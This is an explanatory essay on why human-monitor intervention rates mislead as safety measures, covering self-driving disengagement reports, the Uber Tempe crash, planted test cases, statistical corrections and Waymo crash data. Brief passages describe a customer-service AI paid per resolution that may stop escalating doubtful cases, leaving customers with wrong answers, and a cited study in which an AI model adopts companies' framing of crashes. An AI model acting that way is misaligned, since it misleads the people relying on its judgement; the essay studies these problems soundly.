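In 2020, Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the metric in California's disengagement reports penalises companies that tell their drivers to take over early. He expected competition to push companies towards leaving the car in control in borderline cases, though he didn't accuse them of deliberately taking risks. In his hypothetical example, a test car runs a red light late at night. The driver, told to keep disengagements low, sees no traffic and does nothing.

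Koopman also pointed out that good decisions can make the rate worse. Disengagements will probably rise when a company starts testing in rain or trains its drivers to be more careful. He recommended that California stop requiring the reports, which it did in 2026.

In January 2020, Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of Cruise, wrote that companies choose demonstration routes carefully and avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians to limit disengagements, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or in situations the car could have handled.

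Vogt stood to benefit from this argument, because Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, where driving is difficult. But Cruise did fairly well on the metric he was criticizing. Claims Journal reports that Cruise drove 12,221 miles per disengagement in 2019, more than twice its 2018 figure and close to Waymo's 13,219.

Waymo changed its public view of the disengagement rate within a year. In February 2019, after its miles per disengagement had risen by 96% to 11,017, Waymo (2019) wrote that its lower disengagement rate showed that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, after a rise of only 20%, it wrote on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities. Waymo may have come to agree with the critics, but the metric also made Waymo look less impressive now that Cruise had nearly caught up.

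Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous" because companies did not adequately explain their disengagements. A later US Department of Transportation study by Khan and colleagues supports him, finding that companies gave distinct descriptions of disengagements in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023. Better descriptions would have helped outsiders tell disengagements made out of courtesy from those caused by failures.

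### A driver who held back

The most direct evidence that a target can change a monitor's behaviour comes from Starsky Robotics, which developed self-driving trucks. HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point* gives the company's own account. Early in its development, Starsky displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a status board, and managers made clear that the figure mattered to investors. The figure then improved for several weeks.

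When Starsky's chief technology officer rode in the truck, it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped disengaging unless the truck threatened other traffic, and thought this was doing the company a favour. Managers found out only because of that ride. By Starsky's account, nobody had ordered the driver to hold back or offered a bonus for it. The story involves one driver and includes no numbers, but Starsky had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

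### Uber before the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The evidence that Uber supervised its operators badly is stronger than the evidence that a bad metric caused harm in its programme, though critics often cite the programme as an example of such harm.

Uber tracked its intervention rate and was under pressure to improve it. In early March 2017, its drivers took over every 0.8 miles, according to internal documents described in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017). *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), a New York Times story, reported that a year later Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The local team also hoped to take the new chief executive on a ride without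 human intervention, according to a passage from that story quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

These figures are hard to compare with others. Techwire's *Autopilot vehicle safety improving but hiccups remain* reports one intervention every 0.35 miles from November 2017 until Uber stopped testing, and says Uber described many of them as precautionary. That rate is 37 times what the Arizona target allowed, so the target probably covered only some kinds of takeover.

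Until autumn 2017, each car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then combined the two jobs. The company told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the change let it run more test vehicles and that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person. Some employees had objected on safety grounds, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

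Uber's stated reason suggests a different target, the number of miles driven. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber highly valued total mileage. It also reports that Robbie Miller, a manager who raised concerns before the crash, recommended more than one operator per car and thought Uber could get the safety data it needed with a test fleet up to 85% smaller. Using one operator per car helped Uber drive more miles, but it wouldn't necessarily have reduced interventions per mile.

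The NTSB found that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and found that removing the second operator had made the oversight worse.

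Uber's operator missed the danger because she wasn't watching, not because she saw it and waited too long to protect a statistic. Her pay also gave her no obvious reason to wait. Uber paid her by the hour and based bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*.

Uber later acknowledged in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported in November 2018. If managers focus too much on miles driven without human help, employees may feel pressure not to take control when they should. Former and current employees also described large bonuses for meeting milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. In its internal review after the crash, Uber called for new performance metrics for operators.

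*Uber Whistleblower* (Posky, 2019) reports Miller's claim that measuring miles per disengagement encourages drivers not to take over in unsafe situations. Five days before the crash, Miller had emailed Uber executives about frequent collisions and poor driver training. By 2019, he worked for a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks and praised its approach, so he had a commercial interest. He was describing the whole industry and didn't identify an Uber operator who held back from taking over.

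The NTSB's documents are unclear about how readily operators were supposed to intervene. According to a footnote in the final report, Uber expected them to step in only when a collision was imminent, and not because of a system error. The operations report says they had to take control if the car ran a red light, entered another lane or left its route. The narrower instruction would have produced fewer interventions, but neither document links it to the 13-mile target.

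A different target may have affected the software. According to Business Insider, an Uber product document in November 2017 allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. The change could also have made rides smoother, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this was the motive. Uber now relied on a single operator in emergencies, just after it had removed the second operator.

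Uber returned to two operators per car when it resumed testing in December 2018. It had promised better metrics than disengagements and miles driven. In *Uber ATG Safety Report*, Koopman (2018) welcomed that promise but also wanted data on how often operators became distracted. Such data would have addressed the NTSB's findings more directly.

### Customer-service AI paid per resolution

Some vendors of customer-service AI charge for each *resolution*, a case that their assistant closes without passing it to staff. Intercom, for example, launched its Fin assistant in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, so a customer who gave up in frustration could be counted as a success.

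The bank's assistant from the section on escalation shows who gains from a missed escalation. It receives 1,000 cases. Suppose the vendor charges $1 per resolution and each case handled by staff costs the bank $5. Half the customers who get a wrong answer ask for a person, and the other half give up.

| Per 1,000 cases | Escalates below 80% confidence | Escalates only on request |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions billed | 787 | 952 |
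| Cases that staff handle | 213 | 48 |
| Bank's total cost | $1,852 | $1,192 |
| Customers left with a wrong answer | 13 | 48 |

If the assistant stops escalating doubtful cases, the vendor earns 21% more and the bank saves $660, but 35 more customers, who have no say in the contract, are left with a wrong answer. The bank still gains unless those customers cost it more than about $19 each in complaints or lost business. If the vendor charged a fixed monthly fee, it would have no direct reason to avoid escalations.

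Vendors paid per resolution have a clear incentive to escalate too rarely, but no independent study appears to have measured whether they do or how much harm it causes. Published resolution rates come mostly from the vendors, and customers who give up may not complain. A good test would run the same assistant under different payment schemes and have outsiders grade a random sample of the cases it didn't escalate. Clients can limit the problem by reading transcripts or refusing to pay for cases that customers reopen.

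### When blame makes monitors more cautious

Monitors may also have reasons to intervene too much. After the Tempe crash, one Uber employee told Business Insider that people were "blaming everything" on the operator. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber. A safety driver who knows this might reasonably decide that taking over needlessly is much better than failing to take over when necessary.

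Suppose the monitor in the earlier model treats a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 1,000 times. The best threshold falls from 1.50 to 0.73. Per 10,000 situations, interventions rise from 677 to about 2,330 and misses fall from 0.67 to 0.12. If the original ratio reflected the true harm to society from each error, the monitor is now too cautious, and the company's software looks more than three times as bad as before.

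This may be acceptable for a prototype on a public road. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* argues that companies should tell drivers to disengage if anything seems at all scary, and that a good metric wouldn't penalise them for it. But interventions carry risks too. The NTSB describes an Uber operator who took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

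Blame and targets can affect the same monitor at once. A driver may fear prosecution after a crash and also know that managers want fewer takeovers. An outsider can't tell which pressure is stronger, and so can't correct a company's takeover rate by assuming that its drivers intervene too little.

### Whether companies would corrupt a figure they need

One reply to the incentive argument is that companies need honest intervention data to improve their systems, because engineers may never learn about errors that drivers let pass. Starsky still considered the metric useful for comparing software versions under similar conditions, even after its driver had distorted it. In its 2019 post, Waymo called disengagements in new areas "a good thing" because they help it find problems to fix.

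Aurora, another self-driving company, didn't appear to pursue a lower rate. Urmson (2020), in *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*, says its rate stayed similar by design, at 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, compared with 11.5 the year before. Over that period, its cars moved to busier streets, where they met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians per mile. But Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, told Claims Journal that judging companies by the rate creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure when deciding what to do.

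The need for honest data is a weaker safeguard when a company is short of money. Better engineering data may take two years to benefit the company, but a better takeover rate could help it raise funds next month. The people who set the target may also not realise that they are damaging the data, as happened at Starsky.

A company can avoid this conflict by recording every takeover for its engineers and reporting only some of them to the public. Uber already had operators mark each takeover on a tablet as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if the vehicle behaved unusually without creating a hazard. Leaving out the second group would greatly improve a published rate without asking any operator to wait longer before taking over. Selective reporting misleads investors and regulators, but it is less dangerous to pedestrians than an operator who delays taking over.

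## Ways to make the rates comparable

Even if a company reports every takeover, it can't show how its cars compare with a rival's unless it knows how cautious both companies' monitors are. It can measure this by testing both groups on cases whose danger it already knows.

### Planted test cases

Many airports test their X-ray screeners during normal work using threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. About 100 tests gave a fairly reliable score for one screener, as long as the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. Fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, so a screener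 has to check about 3,400 bags to complete 100 tests. The scores also predicted how well screeners caught testers carrying real prohibited items through security.

The developer of a coding agent can plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A car company can't make its software swerve at a real cyclist, so it would have to use a test track, a simulator or recorded drives, where drivers may behave differently.

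Once a company has measured its monitors' hit rate, h, and false-alarm rate, f, it can work backwards from the intervention rate, R, to the underlying failure rate, p. Solving the earlier formula, R = f + p(h − f), for p gives

p = (R − f) / (h − f)

Rogan and Gladen (1978) published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. The share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. System A from the second section has an intervention rate of 0.02357, and its monitor has a hit rate of 0.841 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02275. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.00082 / 0.818, or 0.001, which is the true rate.

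Nearly all of System A's interventions are false alarms, so R and f are almost equal, and a tiny error in either one greatly changes the difference between them.

| Measured false-alarm rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.02200 | 0.0019 |
| 0.02250 | 0.0013 |
| 0.02275 (correct) | 0.0010 |
| 0.02400 | −0.0005 |

An error of about 1% in the false-alarm rate changes the estimated failure rate by 30%, and an error of 5% can make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a rate. Errors in the hit rate matter much less. If the company measured the hit rate as 0.75 instead of 0.841, the estimate would rise only to 0.0011.

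Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the uncertainty, which shows how many test cases a company needs. If n is the number of real situations, m the number of planted dangerous cases and r the number of planted safe ones, then

variance of p ≈ [R(1 − R)/n + p²h(1 − h)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] / (h − f)²

For System A, 100 planted dangers are plenty, because they add a standard error of only 0.00004. But the company would need about 510,000 planted safe cases to estimate p to within 0.0005, even if it knew R and h exactly.

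Edwards and colleagues' example shows the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. A separate study of the test had found one false positive among 32 people without HIV. With the correction, the estimate falls to 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having checked the test on only those 32 people.

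Collecting more cases doesn't help if they differ from real ones. Edwards and colleagues stress that error rates from a validation study have to carry over to the main study. For a monitor, this means the planted safe cases must look just as alarming, on average, as the safe situations in daily work, which is very hard to arrange to within 1%. Airports often don't measure false alarms this way, because the usual system adds threats to real bags and records only hits and misses. Some systems instead insert whole prerecorded bags, and these can include harmless ones.

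Planted dangers can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. Overall, 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. If monitors recognise the fakes, the measured hit rate will be too high. Frequent tests can also make monitors more cautious, so the company has to measure R while the tests are running and leave the planted cases out of the count.

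The correction works much better when failures are obvious. The monitor with a d′ of 6 and a threshold of 4 intervenes 10.1 times per 10,000 situations and almost never needlessly. If this monitor raised no false alarms in 6,000 safe test cases, which is likely, the company could be 95% confident that f was below 0.0005. The failure rate would then be between about 0.0005 and 0.001. For a monitor like System A's, planted cases are still a good way to compare hit rates between companies, but a poor way to calculate p.

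### The same monitors for every system

A company can also remove differences between monitors by having the same people supervise both systems. In a *crossed design*, every monitor works with every system or software version, in random order and ideally without knowing which one it is. An analyst can then fit a model such as

log(intervention rate) = constant + system + monitor + route

in which each system, monitor and route has its own number to add. The analyst wants the difference between the systems. A nervous driver raises the rate for both systems by the same factor, so the driver's effect cancels out.

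Having the same monitors supervise both systems can make the comparison much more precise. In the earlier calculation, two firms, each with 10 monitors and 200 interventions, could measure the ratio of their rates only to within a factor of about 1.6, mainly because monitors differ. If the same 10 monitors had supervised both systems, the factor would be about 1.2, or slightly higher if some monitors found one system's driving style especially alarming.

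Paz and colleagues used a simple form of this in their campus study. One driver made every intervention, and a device logged each switch between automated and manual control. They also classified each stretch of road as ordinary or more chaotic, such as a pedestrian walkway. This made it possible to compare vehicles on the same kind of road.

A crossed design makes the rates comparable only if monitors use the same threshold for both systems. Drivers who know which car has the new software may trust it more or watch it more closely. A developer testing two versions of a coding agent can easily hide which is which, but this is nearly impossible with cars from two manufacturers. The main drawback for rival companies is that they would have to let outsiders supervise their prototypes, so they might prefer to pay a neutral test laboratory to employ the drivers.

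Sharing monitors also doesn't reduce false alarms. If System A's monitor supervised both systems, System B would look only 3% worse, even though it fails twice as often. The company would need about 6,600 interventions per system, from roughly 280,000 situations each, for a difference that small to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Rivals who won't share vehicles could at least have their monitors judge the same recordings. This might also let analysts estimate the monitors' error rates when nobody knows which situations were dangerous. Walter and Irwig, in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, review methods that do this for medical tests under certain conditions. Suppose three monitors judge whether each recording is dangerous. There are eight possible combinations of yes and no, and since their shares add up to 100%, the data supply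 seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the share of dangerous recordings and each monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate. An analyst can solve for them if the monitors' mistakes are independent. But a failure that looks harmless will fool all three monitors at once, so the method would count it as safe.

### Blind grading of recorded interventions

Companies could remove false alarms by having a panel watch recordings of the interventions and judge what would have happened if nobody had acted. The panel members shouldn't know which company or software version they are watching, and the same panel should grade every company. The panel also needs a common scale. TRL, a British transport research organisation, has proposed seven categories of event, including collisions, near-collisions and violations of road rules. It suggests five levels of severity for collisions, from light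 contact that nobody reports to the police to serious injury or death.

Perfect graders would put systems A and B in the right order, but even quite good ones might not.

| Per 10,000 situations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 235.7 | 23.5 |
| Necessary interventions | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Panel's count if it misjudges 5% of false alarms | 19.8 | 10.7 |
| Necessary interventions plus misses | 10 | 20 |

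If the panel wrongly calls one false alarm in 20 necessary, System A again looks worse than System B, because System A's more cautious monitor produces more false alarms for the panel to misjudge. Evaluators therefore need to give the panel test cases too, to measure its error rates. Even with perfect grading, the measured gap between the systems is smaller than the real one unless the companies also count misses, because System B's monitor let half of its dangerous situations pass.

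Graders need video and sensor data, because a company's written account can mislead them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify crashes from the descriptions that self-driving car companies send to federal regulators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact implied that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the companies' framing. The model also classified 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor for a police report, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag.

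In some descriptions, Jang then changed small details that should not have affected the result. Changing the company's name altered the model's judgement in 14% of these tests. Human graders may be less erratic, but this is a good reason to hide the name from them.

Panels should also report how well graders agree on each question. The screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study agreed closely about whether a threat was in an implausible position (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all about whether its shape looked distorted (0.04). Graders of interventions might agree on whether the car was about to run a red light but not on whether a pedestrian would have stepped back in time. The second judgement has the same weakness as re-simulation because it requires predicting how people would have reacted. Grading is also slow. Waymo's 6.1 million supervised miles included more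 than 29,000 takeovers, so a panel would probably have to grade a random sample.

### Triggers that instruments can detect

Another approach is to count events that a machine can detect, as California now does with hard braking. In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) suggest counting crashes that set off an airbag or change a vehicle's speed by more than a set amount. A vehicle's event data recorder already saves data when the change in speed exceeds such a limit, typically 5 miles per hour. The developer of a coding agent could similarly count attempts to delete files outside the project or to change a live database.

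An objective trigger, such as whether a car was towed after a crash, can still depend on what a company chooses to do. In the federal reports that Jang studied, only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Self-driving cars are disproportionately stationary when someone hits them, so they should need towing less often. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, whatever the damage. When Jang counted every towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, collisions while reversing made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for self-driving cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of these collisions qualified as serious.

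Instruments also record only what they are set up to measure. A car that passes a child at a legal speed but with too little room may not register as an event, and an agent can ruin an analysis without deleting a file. As with hard braking, a safety driver can intervene before the instrument registers anything. Instrument-based counts are therefore most useful for narrow kinds of failure and for systems that nobody supervises.

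### Results over a range of thresholds

A single hit rate also depends on the threshold, since a screener can catch more weapons by flagging more bags. This creates extra work because each flagged bag needs a second search, usually by hand or with a test for traces of explosives, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes. Airports that score screeners only on their hit rate give them a reason to flag too many bags.

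Test organisers can ask monitors to rate how dangerous each case looks, for example from 1 to 10, instead of asking whether they would intervene. An analyst can then calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate that would have resulted if monitors had intervened at 3 or above, 4 or above, and so on. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each cut-off gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. Two groups of monitors with different thresholds but equal sensitivity lie on the same curve.

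| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 2 | Hit rate if d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 69% | 93% |
| 2.3% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.6% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 50% |

This compares the monitors. To compare the systems, the same monitor or automated danger detector could rate recordings of both. For example, a monitor with a d′ of 3 could rate recordings from systems A and B in which no one intervened.

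| Threshold | Flagged for System A, per 10,000 | Flagged for System B, per 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 236 | 244 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 23.5 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.83 |

As the threshold rises, the ratio gets closer to the true value of 2, because false alarms disappear faster than hits. A threshold of 4 would be reckless on the road, since the monitor would miss 84% of dangerous situations, but applying it to recordings endangers nobody. Few events remain at high thresholds, so the company needs to record a lot of driving. The recordings also have to include what the software would have done, which brings back the problems of simulation if a safety driver took over. If System B's ratio were above 1 at some thresholds and below 1 at others, the evaluators couldn't rank the systems without deciding how serious a situation has to be to count.

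### Crash rates with no driver aboard

When nobody aboard a car can take over, a driver's caution no longer affects its crash rate, though remote assistants can still influence it. The largest body of such evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
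| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. This weighting matters because crash rates vary widely by location. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a fleet with 4 injury crashes per million miles would be much better than human drivers in San Francisco and much worse in Los Angeles.

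People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. The choice is reasonable but favours Waymo, and the true share may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, which is still large. The other two benchmarks have no such adjustment.

The unit of counting can change the result. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that were in crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 rather than the 3.3 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

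The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is an attempt to standardise such decisions. A working group from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities began work on it in January 2024. Its fifteen recommendations cover data quality, openness about methods, and interpretation. For example, researchers should count the same kinds of crash on both sides of the comparison, underestimate the car's safety when in doubt, and be careful about drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones.

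The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one car goes from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Miles per disengagement has the same problem.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, reached broadly similar results to Waymo's. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The study is not fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and its lead author, Eric Teoh, helped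 write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff.

Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

Streetsblog USA also calls the human standard "way too low", since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites insurance data for 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests older cars don't explain the gap, but it doesn't address the objection about drunk drivers.

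Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of serious crashes with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with a passenger raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This affects injury rates, but Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's advantage.

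Other limits are harder to dismiss. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, add that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything.

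These methods also can't rank most companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Jang avoided the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that self-driving cars and people have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes where one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of people's. This method can show which kinds of crashes a fleet has, but not how often it crashes. Companies also describe driverless operation differently in federal reports. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" would have found 456 driverless crashes in 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's.

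### Why driverless results come too late

A company can collect these data only after it has removed the safety driver, so they can't help it decide whether removing the driver is safe. Against the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash before the company could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. With one crash, it would need about 23 million miles. If the cars were worse than human drivers, other road users would have been hurt before the company found out.

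A company can reduce the danger by starting with a few cars on easy roads, but the data then arrives more slowly and is less relevant to harder roads. New software causes a similar problem. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions to get enough data, so if the latest version is worse, the overall rate might not show it.

Waymo instead bases the decision on a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Waymo says it uses crash data only to check that judgement afterwards. Evidence from supervised driving therefore matters most before driverless data exist. A company could make the later check much stronger by publishing its expected driverless crash rate before removing the drivers. If its predictions were right in several cities, outsiders would have good reason to trust its method in the next one.

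### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to start from the claim they want to make. They propose an *evaluation contract*, which states the assumptions that connect the data to that claim, and they list five ways the data and the claim can fail to match. The table applies these to the claim that Fleet B's software is safer than Fleet A's because Fleet B had 5 takeovers in 10,000 miles and Fleet A had 100.

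| Mismatch | What the contract has to state | Problem with the claim about Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Why the measure reflects the ability in question | Takeovers also reflect the drivers' caution |
| Exposure | What the events are divided by | None, as both fleets drove 10,000 miles |
| Domain | The conditions to which the claim applies | It holds at most for the streets they drove on |
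| Capture | How people record and classify events | The drivers had different instructions |
| Governance | Who holds the data and chose the comparison | Fleet B's company published its own figure |

Lin and colleagues see no simple solution to the last problem, which is that the company operating a system usually has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Excluding the company would often make a serious evaluation impossible, so they recommend open methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data for independent researchers. They also argue that companies should plan the evaluation before deployment, because they can't recover information they never recorded. For example, a company that doesn't save video of its takeovers can't have a panel grade them later.

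The contract is a proposal not yet tested in practice, and it doesn't measure anything. Fleet B's company could fill in every row honestly and still not know its drivers' hit rate. But readers would then see that the comparison depends on this unknown rate, which they couldn't tell from a headline figure of 0.5 takeovers per 1,000 miles.

### What to publish with an intervention rate

No single method is enough, but several of them together would let outsiders judge what a rate is worth. A company that publishes an intervention rate should also publish:

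- the rule for what counts as an intervention, and the total number before any exclusions
- the exposure, divided by software version and by type of road or task
- the number of monitors, their instructions and any changes to these, with a margin of error that allows for differences between monitors
- the monitors' hit rate and false-alarm rate on planted cases, and how many cases of each kind they saw
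- the share of interventions that blind graders considered necessary, by severity, and how well the graders agreed
- the known misses, including harm that people discovered only later
- who did the analysis, and how outside researchers can get the data to check it
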